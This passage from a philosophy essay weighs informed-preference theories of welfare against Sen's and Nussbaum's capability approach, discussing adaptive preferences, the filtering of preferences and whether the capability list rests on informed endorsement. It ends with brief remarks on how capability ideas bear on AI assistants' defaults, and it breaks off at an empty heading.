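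An example with numbers shows how this allows sacrifice. Suppose the father's wish for his sons has a strength of 50. If he lives, he will have other satisfactions worth 4 a year for thirty years, after subtracting his spells of guilt. If he dies, his life gains at most 50 from the wish, even counting satisfactions that come after death. If he lives, his life gains 120 from the other satisfactions and loses 50 from the frustrated wish, a net gain of 70. Living would therefore have been better for him, although he preferred to die.

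If the wish has a strength of 80, however, dying is worth 80 and living is worth only 40, so he sacrifices nothing. The more he loves his sons, the less he gives up by dying for them, which seems odd. Heathwood argues that some alleged sacrifices his theory doesn't recognize look much less like sacrifices once we describe them correctly. That may be right in some cases. A man who could never have been happy after failing his sons perhaps did lose less.

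Parfit has a different objection to adding up satisfactions. In his example, someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and gives you a lifetime's supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. The daily satisfactions would outweigh your regret at being addicted, so the theory implies that you are better off. To avoid this, Parfit prefers to count only desires about one's life as a whole, or about large parts of it. But if we ask the father which whole life he prefers, without restricting his reasons, Overvold's problem returns. So Heathwood shows that a preference theory can allow self-sacrifice without restrictions, but only by adding up satisfactions, which has its own implausible results. His theory also still counts the stranger's recovery.

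### Whether capabilities have the same problem

Sen can say that the father's agency achievement rose while his well-being fell. Sen can also say that the stranger's recovery fulfilled one of Parfit's goals without counting it as part of Parfit's well-being.

But Sen still needs a way to tell which achievements belong to a person's well-being. He can't in general rely on whether she *feels* worse off, the test suggested by the contrast between sympathy and commitment, because he thinks people can be content with serious deprivation. If feelings are a poor guide to how well someone's own life is going, they are also a poor guide to which of her concerns are part of it. Being a good parent, for example, is something a person does or is, so it could be one of the functionings that make up the father's well-being.

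Nussbaum calls Sen's distinction between well-being and agency obscure and thinks he should drop it. Wells replies that the two are ways of looking at a person, like the filters an astronomer puts on a telescope, and that they can overlap. This is a good defence of the lectures, and it explains why the table for Gandhi is informative even if his cause was part of his own good. But it doesn't help an official decide whether Farida needs support, because the official has to know what to count.

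Widening the standard from well-being to agency also brings back the problem of people who want too little. Suppose we measured agency freedom by how many of a person's goals are within her reach. A woman who wants to end hunger in her state would have little agency freedom, and Lalita would have a great deal, since the pottery already runs as she thinks it should. Sen can reply that freedom includes alternatives a person doesn't want, and that the goals that matter are those people have *reason* to value. But then somebody has to say which goals those are, including goals about other people's lives.

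Well-being freedom is also easier to measure than agency freedom. Life expectancy measures an achievement, but Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, treats it as an indicator of freedom because people who can live longer nearly always do. In 1984 South Africa's national income per head was more than six times Sri Lanka's, but its life expectancy was 54 years, compared with 70 in Sri Lanka. An official can learn something from such figures about the options people have. Agency freedom has no comparable figure because people have such different goals for the world outside their own lives.

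Nussbaum avoids most of this because her list includes only a few opportunities to care about others, such as concern for other species and a say in politics. She doesn't have to decide whether Farida's statement was good for Farida. She can object that Farida's capability set included the job or the statement, but not both, and ask why anyone should have to choose. That complaint is about the police, and it describes what went wrong better than any figure for Farida's welfare.

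### Agency as the basis of the list

The philosopher Rutger Claassen makes agency the basis for choosing capabilities. *An Agency-based Capability Theory of Justice* (2017) responds to the common criticisms that Nussbaum's list depends too much on one ideal of the good life and that Sen leaves too much to public discussion. It proposes that the basic capabilities are those a person needs to move freely and autonomously between social practices. Claassen later divides them into capabilities for empowerment in civil society, a decent level of subsistence, and participation in democratic decisions. According to a review of *Capabilities in a Just Society* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people should be able to leave a practice or have a fair chance to reform it.

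Claassen asks what anyone needs in order to have goals and act on them, so there is no need to sort a person's goals. Neither the father's devotion to his sons nor the ambition to end hunger entitles anyone to a larger share. Lalita lacks something important whatever she thinks of it, because no pottery within reach treats women better and she has no vote with which to change this one. Ruth entered her order from another way of life, so on this theory we should ask whether she could still leave the order.

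The theory therefore handles the scope problem better than Sen's agency freedom does, but it does so by covering only what people need in order to choose. It can't be used to judge how well Farida's life went after she chose. It also relies on the idea that being able to move between practices is valuable. Claassen and Düwell (2013), in *The Foundations of Capability Theory. Comparing Nussbaum and Gewirth*, look for support in the philosopher Alan Gewirth's principle that all agents have rights to the necessary preconditions of their agency. The principle supports a right to food and physical safety much more plausibly than a right to a vote at a pottery, since Lalita plainly acts on goals of her own without a vote.

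### Where the line comes from

Sen's distinction between a person's own good and her other goals works better than a preference theorist's, mainly because mistakes in drawing it matter less. If Sen misclassifies one of Farida's goals, it still counts under agency. If a preference theorist who has only a theory of welfare leaves a goal out of her welfare, it doesn't count at all. If he includes it, his measure of her welfare can fail to show what she gave up for it. A defender of informed preferences could copy Sen by keeping two accounts, one of everything she would want on reflection and one of what she would want for herself.

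Neither the idea of an informed preference nor the idea of a functioning determines which goals are about a person's own life, and so which belong to well-being and which only to agency. Informed-preference theories and the capability approach both have to rely on a prior judgement about what makes something part of a person's life. Almost everyone judges that the stranger's recovery is not part of the life of the person who wants it.

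Whether Lalita's case counts against informed preferences depends on this judgement. If she thinks the pottery's rules are right for workshops but costly for her, a preference theorist with two accounts can agree with Nussbaum that she has lost 25,000 rupees a year. If working in a place run by men is part of what she wants for her own life, the disagreement remains. We could ask her whether she would still refuse the money if the workshop's rules stayed the same and nobody knew she had it. Her answer would be good evidence, but she may never have separated her view of how workshops should be run from what she wants for her own life.

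## Whether filtering preferences presupposes an objective good

Deciding which goals belong to a person's own life requires a judgement that her preferences don't supply. Nussbaum thinks defenders of idealized preferences rely on such judgements far more widely. She thinks any acceptable procedure for correcting preferences will contain so many values that "it collapses, in effect, into a substantive good approach", meaning one that starts, as hers does, from an account of what is good for people. If she is right, Harsanyi and Brandt reach verdicts like hers only because they started from similar views without stating them.

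### Three kinds of value

Suppose a health worker wants to know what Jayamma would really prefer to be done with her husband's wages. She might tell Jayamma how much he earns and check Jayamma's arithmetic. She might wait until he is out of the house and promise that the answer will have no consequences. Or she might keep asking until Jayamma says he should hand over half.

All of these conditions involve values. Checking the facts and the sums relies on standards of good reasoning. Waiting for the husband to leave relies on a view about the conditions in which people deliberate freely. Holding out for half relies on a view about which lives are good, because the health worker has decided the answer in advance. We can test for a view of this last sort by asking whether someone could meet the condition and still give either answer. Jayamma could know what her husband earns, speak in private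 and still say that the money is his.

Nussbaum's conclusion follows only if the filters contain a view about which lives are good. Standards of reasoning and conditions of free deliberation are also values, but even together they are not a list of goods.

Fumagalli reports an objection from the economists McQuillin and Sugden, that the ideas of complete information and unlimited cognition are "inescapably normative". This seems right, since somebody has to decide which facts matter and what counts as reasoning well. But saying that Jayamma has added up her bills correctly is also normative, and it doesn't imply anything about how she should live. The choice of facts doesn't have to reflect the health worker's idea of a good life either, because she can treat a fact as relevant if learning it would change what Jayamma wants. Fumagalli accepts that economists make evaluative assumptions when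 they work out people's informed preferences. He attributes this to welfare being a "thick" notion, one that both describes and evaluates, so he doesn't regard it as a special weakness of his theory.

### What Harsanyi and Brandt put into their filters

Harsanyi requires "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice" but doesn't describe it. Nussbaum considers three women who seem not to be in such a state: Vasanti, who was terrified about how she would survive without her violent husband; Jayamma, who was used to unequal control of income; and Mrinal, the narrator of Tagore's "Letter from a Wife", who thought of herself as worth little. Nussbaum says that to deal with all three, Harsanyi would have to require the absence of fear and traditional hierarchy, and a sense of one's own worth and dignity.

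These requirements don't all contain the same kind of value. It is hard to think about your options when you are terrified, whatever kind of life is best for you. A sense of one's own worth is more ambiguous. It might mean only that a woman thinks her interests count, and she could think that and still promise obedience, as Ruth did when she joined her order. Or it might mean that she thinks she should have what a man has. On that reading, Lalita, who would turn down equal pay at the pottery, fails the test because of the very preference we wanted to examine.

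| Condition | Kind of value | Could Lalita meet it and still refuse equal pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts and careful reasoning | good reasoning | yes |
| No fear of her husband or employer | free deliberation | yes |
| No influence from prestige, reward or punishment | free deliberation | yes |
| She thinks her own interests count | free deliberation | yes |
| She thinks she should have what a man has | which lives are good | no |

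Brandt claims that his cognitive psychotherapy is value-free. Nussbaum replies that he values independence, liberty and self-driven choice, and that his ban on prestige and punishment expresses those values. She is right that the method isn't value-free, but Brandt could also defend the ban on grounds of accuracy. Nussbaum notes that women in oppressive surroundings often say one thing in front of their oppressors and another to people they trust, or show their disagreement through covert actions. An interviewer who speaks to a woman alone may simply get a better record of what she already wants.

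Some of Brandt's results depend on more than this. He says that people who worry intensely about others' opinions falsely believe that those opinions are crucially important for an adult. But how important they are depends on what one cares about. In an article on suicide, he judges it irrational to kill oneself over a lost love, because someone with a vigorous plan has a good chance of meeting another person they like at least as well. Nussbaum calls this a substantive moral position "masquerading as value-free science", and it is hard to disagree.

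She makes the same complaint about the wealthy man who eats stale bread because he grew up poor. Brandt calls the man's desire to save exaggerated, and she asks how we can know that without a theory of how much he should want to save. Brandt predicts that such desires will weaken once people become aware of their causes, so he could answer her by defining an exaggerated desire as one that weakens in this way. But if the man came to understand his childhood perfectly and went on eating stale bread, Brandt would then have to call his thrift rational.

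Brandt must therefore choose between a procedure that doesn't assume which lives are good and a guarantee that the procedure will produce independent people free of superstition. Harsanyi faces the same choice. Nussbaum's argument succeeds against anyone who wants the guarantee.

### Videos that teach confidence and videos that teach submission

Lila Datania made her videos with SEWA, the Self-Employed Women's Association, an organization of poor working women in India. Nussbaum says that seeing other poor women employed as health workers gave viewers new information and a stronger sense of their own possibilities and worth. We naturally think of this as progress.

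She then asks us to imagine videos that taught women to hide in the house all day, or to believe they were made for physical abuse. She points out that violent pornography can teach attitudes like these. Such videos would change what women want, as the earlier ones did, but we would call only the earlier change a correction. Nussbaum thinks we distinguish the two because we already believe that self-respect and economic agency are good, and she doubts that any purely formal test could distinguish them.

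Truth is one candidate for such a test. It is true that poor women can train as health workers and false that anybody is made for abuse. This test may be enough for the crudest videos, but a film can mislead without stating anything false. An honest documentary might follow obedient wives who are content and whose husbands treat them well. A SEWA video might show three women who became health workers and leave out ten who tried and gave up.

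Another possible test is whether the change lasts. According to Nussbaum, Elster thinks changes of desire based on learning and experience are usually irreversible, while adaptive preferences often reverse when circumstances do. For example, someone may prefer the city while living in the city and the country while living in the country. The women near Mahabubnagar would not go back to their old way of life, so by this test their change looks like learning. But people can become permanently submissive, so permanence isn't enough to show that a change came from learning.

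A better test would show women both videos, half of them in one order and half in the other. Suppose nine in ten end up wanting to train as health workers, whichever video they saw last. The SEWA video's effect then lasts after women see the other video, but the other video's effect doesn't last after they see the SEWA video. This gives a defender of informed preferences a formal reason to call the SEWA video the correction. If instead most women want whatever the last video encouraged, the test favours neither video.

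The SEWA video would probably win, at least on health work. But if nine in ten women ended up wanting to hide in the house, a defender of informed preferences who accepted that result would really be relying on the test. Most of us would look for a flaw in the experiment, and if we found none, we would still doubt that the women had corrected a mistake. To that extent Nussbaum is right about how we judge these cases, but it doesn't follow that a defender of informed preferences has to judge them the same way.

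### Preferences for other people's harm

Harsanyi's exclusion of sadism, envy and malice can change what society should do. Suppose Meera would gain 3 units of utility from the literacy class, and her husband, out of spite, would gain 5 from keeping her away. She should stay at home if we count both gains, but go to the class if we exclude his.

Harsanyi justifies excluding spiteful preferences by arguing that utilitarianism rests on goodwill and human sympathy, which make us all members of one moral community. A spiteful person still belongs to it, but "not with his whole personality". Nussbaum concludes that Harsanyi is really interested in respect for persons as equals, an idea closer to Kant than to the utilitarians, and that his view only appears to rest on preferences.

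This is a good criticism of Harsanyi's theory of what society should do, but not of his theory of what is good for a person. He can say that the husband is better off if he gets his way, but that nobody should count this in the husband's favour. Excluding the preference then relies on a value about how we should treat one another, not about which lives are good for those who live them. Fumagalli notes that defenders of informed preferences disagree about whether to exclude such preferences, partly because some think morality is separate from a person's own good.

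Excluding spiteful preferences also helps Meera less than it appears to. Her husband may bear her no ill will and sincerely believe that wives belong at home. His preference that she stay home would then not be spiteful, so we would still have to count it. To exclude it, we would need to set aside preferences about how other people live, and a result of Sen's supports doing something like this. In his example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

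Both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, so Prude reading it should rank higher. If each man may decide about his own reading, Lewd reading it should rank above nobody reading it, because Lewd wants to read it, and nobody reading it should rank above Prude reading it, because Prude would rather not. These rankings form a circle. If we ignore what each man wants the other to read, the circle disappears and Lewd reads the book. But if we ignored every preference about other people's lives, we would also ignore Farida's wish that the police stop beating prisoners. We need some view about liberty and harm to decide which of these preferences to keep.

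The political theorist Robert Goodin hoped to find reasons for such exclusions within people's own preferences. In "Laundering Preferences", a chapter in a 1986 volume on social choice theory, he compares filtering the preferences that go into a social decision with blocking certain results, as rights usually do. He favours filtering, because he thinks a government that counts a degrading preference disrespects the person degraded, even if it then blocks the result.

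Some of Goodin's reasons for filtering preferences are familiar, such as people's second-order preferences. Another is that people may agree to stop meddling in one another's lives if everybody else does too. This works when everyone is able to interfere with everyone else. But Goodin accepts that the majority will never need the restraint of some persistent minorities, and he thinks only the majority's moral principles can explain why it tolerates rules that protect those minorities. The men in Meera's village may never need the women's restraint either.

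Goodin also argues that a preference can imply another that the person denies having. His example is a sadist who enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognizes that men have greater dignity. Since the sadist's pleasure depends on that recognition, Goodin infers that he has an implicit preference for public policy to respect human dignity. The argument is ingenious but not very convincing, because the sadist needs other people to respect his victim and can consistently want an exception for himself.

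Goodin says we may ultimately want to launder preferences more thoroughly than reasons of this kind allow, and that we would then have to fall back on ideals that don't come from preferences.

### Why a preference theorist should correct preferences at all

David Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, raises a more general problem for subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because she wants them. If her wanting something makes it good for her, why consult the desires she would have if better informed, rather than the ones she has?

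Enoch compares filtering preferences with telling the time. We change a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to be right. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, a weak battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, it makes sense to improve someone's desires if they are a way of finding out what is good for her, but subjectivists deny that they are. Subjectivists might say that appealing to informed desires gives more plausible verdicts. Enoch answers that if this is their only reason, the correction is ad hoc, because they have adjusted the theory to fit answers they already wanted.

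Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends the subjectivists. He agrees that idealization reveals existing facts, but says they are facts about what the options would be like. In one example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and in that sense doesn't want the one she would actually get. A subjectivist therefore has a reason to discount her desire without assuming that unhappy marriages are bad.

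Sobel illustrates this with an ice-cream test. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might have her cleanse her palate between samples, change the order of the flavours, and make sure her toothpaste hasn't affected the taste. We can do all this without knowing or caring which flavour will win, and can even run the test blind. He adds that full information would be a strange choice for subjectivists trying to rig their theory to get the answers they wanted, since critics complain that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want.

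This is a good reply with respect to information. It covers Vasanti's case very well, because she rejected leaving as she imagined it, with nowhere to go. It may also justify removing fear when fear gives someone a false picture of her options.

But Sobel admits that subjectivism is more contentious outside matters of taste, and the ice-cream test shows why subjectivism is hard to extend to adaptation. The testers remove the toothpaste because it isn't part of how ice cream tastes to the person, but they leave her palate alone. It is unclear whether Lalita's upbringing is more like the toothpaste or the palate. An accurate forecast would tell her what earning as much as the men would be like given the attitudes she has, and she might well dislike it. To justify removing those attitudes first, we need a reason unrelated to accuracy.

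Enoch exempts one kind of subjectivist from his conclusion. His arguments don't rule out idealization for someone who says our ordinary idea of value is confused and proposes a replacement. Sobel points out that many leading subjectivists, including Brandt and Railton, offered their theories in this spirit. Enoch rejected the rest of Sobel's defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked how many roles idealization can play in a subjectivist theory. The filters considered here seem to play different roles, since a reason for giving Lalita more facts need not be a reason for giving her different attitudes.

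Fumagalli answers a related objection, that a thing isn't good for someone just because she would prefer it on reflection and with proper information. One of his replies is that a preference theorist can agree that several things, perhaps including health and friendship, are good in themselves for people, and add that they are good because satisfying people's informed preferences is good. He also says that disputed cases, such as preferences about strangers, are difficult for other theories too. Both replies are reasonable defences of the idea that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, but they don't show that filtering preferences can be done without relying on a view about which lives are good.

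His reason for requiring information and consistency is more relevant to Nussbaum's charge. He says that people who satisfy informed and consistent preferences tend to get higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". If we could measure those payoffs without asking what anyone prefers, welfare would consist of the payoffs, and the filter would only make preferences a better guide to them, as a new battery makes Enoch's watch a better guide to the time. His examples allow a better reading, in which people who fail his conditions do badly by their own standards. Badly informed people fail to achieve their own goals, and someone with circular preferences can be led into trades that are certain to lose money. This supports his conditions but gives him no ground for correcting Lalita, who is achieving her goals.

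### Whose explanation survives

If a filter contains only standards of reasoning and conditions of free deliberation, preference theorists can still say that clean water is good for a woman because she would want it if she knew the facts and could think without fear. Nussbaum explains the water's value differently, so even if the two approaches agreed in every case, idealized preferences would not capture why Nussbaum thinks the water matters.

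Preference theorists could adopt a filter that also makes everyone want to be an equal. They would then agree with Nussbaum about Lalita, but Lalita's corrected preference would no longer explain why equality is good for her, because they would have put equality into the filter on the assumption that it is good. They would be accepting Nussbaum's explanation and giving up their own.

The two sides come closest on free deliberation. Nussbaum cites the legal theorist Cass Sunstein, who argues that laws help create people's preferences and so cannot be justified simply by appeal to them. He concludes that a democracy has to protect the process by which people form preferences freely. A preference theorist who accepts this has a reason to want schooling, safety from violence and the ability to question custom for everyone, much as Nussbaum does. But the preference theorist wants them because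 people's preferences are a poor guide to their good without them, while Nussbaum counts them as part of a good human life. If someone like Ruth, who is 70 and content in her order, will never reconsider, the preference theorist does not have this reason to protect her ability to do so, but Nussbaum still has hers.

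## Whether the capability list itself rests on informed endorsement

Nussbaum objects that Harsanyi and Brandt build values like hers into their filters on preferences. But she consults what informed people want when she decides which capabilities matter most, so her list may itself be a set of idealized preferences that a philosopher has worked out in advance. If so, preference theorists could accept the whole list and claim to have explained it.

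### Dignity first, desire second

Nussbaum places her view between two extremes. On one, every existing preference counts equally, which implies that Jayamma's low wages should stay low if she accepts them. On the other, which Nussbaum calls platonism, what people want is irrelevant to what is good.

Her main argument for the list is closer to platonism. She asks which opportunities a person needs for a life worthy of human dignity, and compares the answers with the moral judgements we are surest of. When they conflict, we revise whichever we trust less. John Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium. Suppose a draft of the list left out bodily integrity. A society could then meet the draft's standard while letting Vasanti's husband beat her. We are surer that this is wrong than we are of the draft, so we change the draft.

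This argument doesn't rely on what Vasanti wants. Nussbaum trusts our sense of which capabilities are central at least as much as our sense of what a good procedure would be, so she sees no need to derive the list from a procedure. She also treats habit unevenly. When choosing basic principles, she counts women's preference for having political rights if they have grown used to having them, but she doesn't count their preference for having none if they have grown used to that.

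Desire then serves as supporting evidence. If people from many cultures agree on the list when they can talk without intimidation or hierarchy, it is more likely to be right. They may also notice something a philosopher has missed. Nussbaum used to value property only as a means to other things, partly because she associated property rights with libertarian attacks on redistribution. But women she met in India cared a great deal about equal inheritance and owning land in their own names. She decided that her thinking had been muddled and gave property a much more prominent place.

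Nussbaum also makes desire a small part of the justification itself, for two reasons. The first is political stability. Basic principles are hard to justify if people won't go on supporting them, and she wants that support to be real agreement, not just a truce. The second is respect for persons, and here she disagrees with Scanlon. He argued that desires matter to an account of the good life only because satisfying them can be pleasant and because they can draw our attention to things that are good anyway. Either way, we could leave the desire out and talk about the pleasure or the good thing. Nussbaum replies that people are "active and striving beings", and that their reaching out for something is itself some reason to secure it politically.

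### Whether people give capabilities back

Nussbaum's best evidence that people will go on supporting the list is that those who gain a central capability don't want to lose it. She reports that women who have learned to read find literacy valuable, even delightful, and would not want to undo the change. She says the same of health, learning to stand up to domestic violence, and political liberty.

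Literacy is an awkward example because nobody can easily give it back. A woman who regretted learning to read would still be able to read, so it would be more informative to ask whether she sends her daughters to the class. People also become attached to what they have, as the students with the mugs did, so we should expect some reluctance to give up a capability whatever it is worth. Nussbaum cites this endowment effect, through Sunstein, as a reason not to trust existing preferences. But it probably explains little of the women's attachment to literacy, because they describe delight in reading, not just a dislike of losing it.

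The harder cases are women who return to the home after working outside it, or to the veil after going without. Nussbaum accepts that this happens but says these women have changed how they live, not what they are entitled to. To show they reject the capability, we would have to find informed women who had enjoyed all the central capabilities and wanted to deny them to *all* women. Nussbaum thinks such women are much rarer. Her example is Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman who regretted giving up the veil. When a political lobby asked her to help make veiling mandatory for all Pakistani women, Khala vehemently opposed it. She thought men should restrain themselves instead of depriving other women of a choice.

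But a person can also want to be without an option herself, which goes further than no longer using it but stops short of wanting to abolish it for everyone. Ruth gave up her salary and her vote in the union when she joined her religious order, and she has never wanted to abolish salaries or unions. Hamida Khala's case shows that a woman can prefer a traditional life and still want other women to have the choice. Nussbaum needs this for political principles, since they apply to everybody. It doesn't show that each informed woman wants every item on the list for herself, which a preference theorist would need to reach the same verdict about each woman's welfare.

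Iran seems to be a counterexample even to the political claim, because women there who had experienced other ways of life apparently did campaign for general restrictions. Nussbaum answers that they are extremely unlikely to have foreseen and wanted such a repressive regime. This is plausible, but it discounts what the women campaigned for on the ground that they lacked information, which is the kind of correction Harsanyi makes. Nussbaum adds that the regime has not been stable, because it thwarts central capabilities. This reply is weaker, because the Islamic Republic was already 21 years old when her book appeared in 2000, and a government can be unstable for many reasons.

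The claim fails outright for one item, as Nussbaum acknowledges. She added the ability to live in relationship with animals and nature because Scandinavian participants in her project insisted that no life could be truly human without it. Some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought the addition frivolous when people were suffering. Nussbaum observes that people who get used to nature can also get used to living without much of it, so learning can change preferences in either direction. She concludes that we should have less confidence in the item, though she still believes it belongs on the list.

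### How independent the two routes are

Nussbaum expects a good procedure for consulting informed people to produce much the same list as the argument from dignity. Agreement between the two methods is reassuring only if one could have gone wrong without the other. Her procedure requires that people be treated as equals, free from intimidation, able to learn about the world and secure against desperate want. She notes that these conditions are closely related to items on the list. Participants are therefore likely to think education and physical safety important. Their views on land, play or animals are more informative, because the conditions don't favour any particular answer there.

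The argument from dignity isn't entirely independent of endorsement either. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, finds three methods for selecting capabilities in Nussbaum's work, one of which is to interpret how people actually understand themselves as human. But judging that a life lacks dignity is different from wanting something. Ruth can judge that everyone is entitled to fair pay without wanting any pay herself. So even if the judgements and desires come from the same people, the desires can still provide a partial check on the judgements.

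The evidence is also incomplete, because Nussbaum's stories are mostly about what women come to want for themselves. Political agreement would have to include men, and she says we have hardly begun to measure how far habit, family pressure and fear of change lead men who are not malicious to resist equality. Harsanyi's rule against counting malicious preferences doesn't exclude theirs.

Jaggar (2006), in *Reasoning about well-being*, objects to both of Nussbaum's methods. Jaggar points out that Nussbaum has had few long conversations with people from non-Western backgrounds outside universities and development organizations, and that readers learn about them through Nussbaum's interpretation. Westerners have also dominated the larger discussions, with little sign that anyone corrected for differences in power. As for the argument from dignity, different sets of principles might fit different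 people's firmest judgements. If a philosopher keeps the intuitions she shares and calls the others adaptive, the fit proves little. Jaggar adds that this is unjust as well as unreliable, because "we" decide whose desires are corrupt without seriously considering that our own might be.

Jaggar's complaint about evidence seems right, and it gives us reason to doubt how much informed agreement there is. This matters more the more weight we put on agreement. The charge that Nussbaum keeps only the intuitions she already shares is less fair, since she changed her mind about property after listening to people who disagreed with her, though she still decided which disagreements to learn from.

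Nussbaum had already tried to answer the charge of colonialism by citing Jawaharlal Nehru, who wrote in a British prison that Indians had come to think like good servants in a country house and to accept their place as natural. He thought recognizing this was the beginning of a search for independence. The example shows that people can criticize adaptive preferences without being colonial, but Nehru was writing about preferences that he and his own people had held, so it doesn't answer Jaggar's worry about a visitor who judges other people's preferences for them. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* responds to Jaggar by proposing to justify the capabilities through discourse ethics instead, on which, roughly, a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in free and equal discussion. This would give the women in Nussbaum's stories more authority over the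 list, and would also make it depend more on endorsement.

### Sen's "reason to value"

Sen does not offer a list, so he has none to justify. He objects to "one predetermined canonical list" that a theorist draws up without public discussion, because it gives people no say in what belongs on it and why. He refers instead to the capabilities that people "have reason to value". Crocker (2008), in *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities*, says that Sen gradually came to think that groups, not philosophers, should select and weigh capabilities.

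Sugden has asked why people need a reason to value what they value. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, explains that Sen distrusts values formed from a single position. The sun and the moon look the same size from the earth, and we will believe they are unless we allow for distance. Similarly, a woman may see no value in schooling if she lives in a society that bans it for girls. Sen wants people to compare their views with those of people in other positions and keep the values they still endorse. These values are much like informed preferences, except that people reach them through actual discussion, so nobody has to guess what they would have concluded.

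Jansson argues that Sen is nevertheless committed to perfectionism, the view that some things are good for people whatever they would want in any circumstances. On his reading, Sen treats deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated about whether it is, so Sen must also value in advance the capabilities people need to take part. Jansson thinks the purpose of this scrutiny is to make people autonomous, and concludes that Sen assumes the value of autonomy instead of deriving it.

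Sen might reply that he means only formal autonomy, which a person has if her preferences fit together or she endorses them on reflection, whatever they are. Jansson gives two reasons why this won't help. First, even formal autonomy is an ideal of people as self-aware, critical and independent, and it excludes other ways of deciding what to value, such as relying on tradition, authority or religion. Second, formal autonomy is too weak for Sen's purposes, because a prisoner who has come to believe that he deserves his torture could still be formally autonomous.

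Jansson moves too quickly from the value of a method to a view about the good life. A judge who insists on cross-examination need not think that witnesses live better lives because of it. Similarly, Sen can value discussion because it exposes mistakes. Scrutiny excludes only people who rely on authority without examining it. Ruth could listen to every criticism of her vow of obedience and still keep it. The requirement of scrutiny is a condition on how someone reaches her values, not on what they are.

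But Jansson is right about the capabilities that discussion requires. If the women in a village can't follow the debate or are afraid to speak, Sen can't trust the result. So he relies on a short list after all, which must include some education, physical safety and freedom of speech. Jansson thinks Sen could accept this without his approach losing its appeal.

The rest of what matters seems to be open to revision. Baujard and Gilardone (2015) took the title of *Sen is not a capability theorist* from a remark Sen made in conversation. They argue that he introduced capability mainly to show what was wrong with utility, and that public reasoning could lead people to judge their society by something other than capability. If so, Sen's position depends much more on informed endorsement than Nussbaum's does.

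### If informed people rejected an item

Suppose everyone in a country has had good schools, physical safety and the vote for three generations. In secret ballots every ten years, nine in ten adults say they would rather abolish elections and have judges appoint the government. They know how other countries work, and nobody threatens them. Nussbaum's list includes political participation. What should happen to that item depends on which of three views of the list we take.

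If the capability list is an estimate of idealized preferences, an item that people would reject on reflection should be removed, because the estimate was wrong. This view fits how Nussbaum came to emphasize property, but not her uneven treatment of habit. Habitual preferences for and against political rights are equally weak evidence of what women would want on reflection, yet Nussbaum counts only those in favor.

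If endorsement is only evidence for the list, as on Scanlon's view, the item might stay, but we should be less sure of it. Suppose we began 95 per cent confident that the vote belongs on the list. We also think informed people would reject it like this one time in a hundred if it belongs there and one time in two if it doesn't. Our confidence should then fall to about 28 per cent, and we should probably drop the item. If we instead think informed people reject valuable things one time in five, our confidence should fall only to about 88 per cent. In practice, then, someone who treats endorsement as evidence can differ from someone who treats the list as an estimate only as far as she thinks informed people make mistakes.

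Nussbaum's answer fits the view that the list and informed endorsement support each other. She says that if the vast majority of people persistently didn't desire these capabilities, we might still have some arguments that they were good for people, but "one very important political reason would be lost". On this view, the ballots reduce our confidence and also remove a separate reason for treating the vote as a basic entitlement. Elections that nine in ten citizens want to abolish are unlikely to be stable and are harder to defend as a way of respecting what people want. The argument from dignity would remain, so the vote might lose its place as a basic entitlement and still be good for people to have.

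Nussbaum treats the item about animals and nature the same way. She keeps it on the list but says we can't confidently propose it as part of an international agreement, because people differ about it even in the best circumstances.

Mutual support seems the best account of a *political* list, because governments have to justify basic principles to the people who live under them. It is less plausible as an account of what is good for a person, because stability and respect are reasons for a government to provide something but don't explain why having it makes anyone's life go better. Nussbaum says only that desire helps make the capabilities good "for political purposes". For welfare itself, it is more plausible that endorsement is only evidence of what is good for a person.

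The people who draw up a political list also have to agree on what "reasonable" means. *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities (2025)* discusses an objection from Iris van Domselaar. Nussbaum wants reasonable citizens to agree on the list, whatever their religion or philosophy. If "reasonable" has little content, their agreement only records what they happen to accept, which might include dropping the vote. If we count people as reasonable only when they accept the list, their agreement adds no support. The imagined ballots are a test only because we described the voters as informed and unafraid without saying what they should conclude.

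Some items, such as education, would stay on the list under any of these views. Suppose the country voted to close its schools instead. The first generation would make an informed choice, but their grandchildren, without schooling, would not. Any theory that relies on informed endorsement would therefore require reopening the schools to find out what the grandchildren wanted. The right to vote isn't protected in the same way, because people can learn about politics and argue about it without elections.

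Even if the list rested entirely on informed endorsement, it would not give preference theorists the account of welfare they want, because they judge Lalita's life by what *she* would want. A list based on endorsement would include equal pay because most informed people want it, so by that list she would lack something she would refuse. In the country that wants to abolish elections, one adult in ten still wants to vote. If we treated the list as an estimate of what most people want, we would drop the vote, and these citizens would be worse off by their own informed preferences. Keeping the vote would protect them, and the other nine in ten could stay at home on election day, though they would not get the government they prefer.

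## Where the two standards ask an assistant to behave differently

Nussbaum wrote her list of capabilities for constitutions, to set out what a government owes every citizen. Advising one person is a different task. Someone who asks an AI assistant to rewrite a letter usually lacks none of the capabilities on the list. If the assistant made the user write it to develop their imagination, it would take away the kind of choice that Nussbaum wants governments to respect.

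Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, stay closer to the approach's original purpose of assessing policies. They extend it to AI tools, mainly in medicine, by asking whether a tool widens or narrows a central capability. The answer depends on conversion factors, the circumstances that let people turn a thing into a real opportunity. A bicycle gives people many opportunities in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but very few in a desert. Similarly, a correct answer about equal-pay law does little for a woman who can't afford to bring a case.

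The list of capabilities matters more for an assistant's defaults than for any one conversation. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. If an assistant mentions only one treatment whenever someone asks about back pain, many people will never hear of the others. The developer who sets that default has something like a public official's power over people's options, and can't find out what each person would want on reflection.

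### Capabilities as a limit and as a threshold

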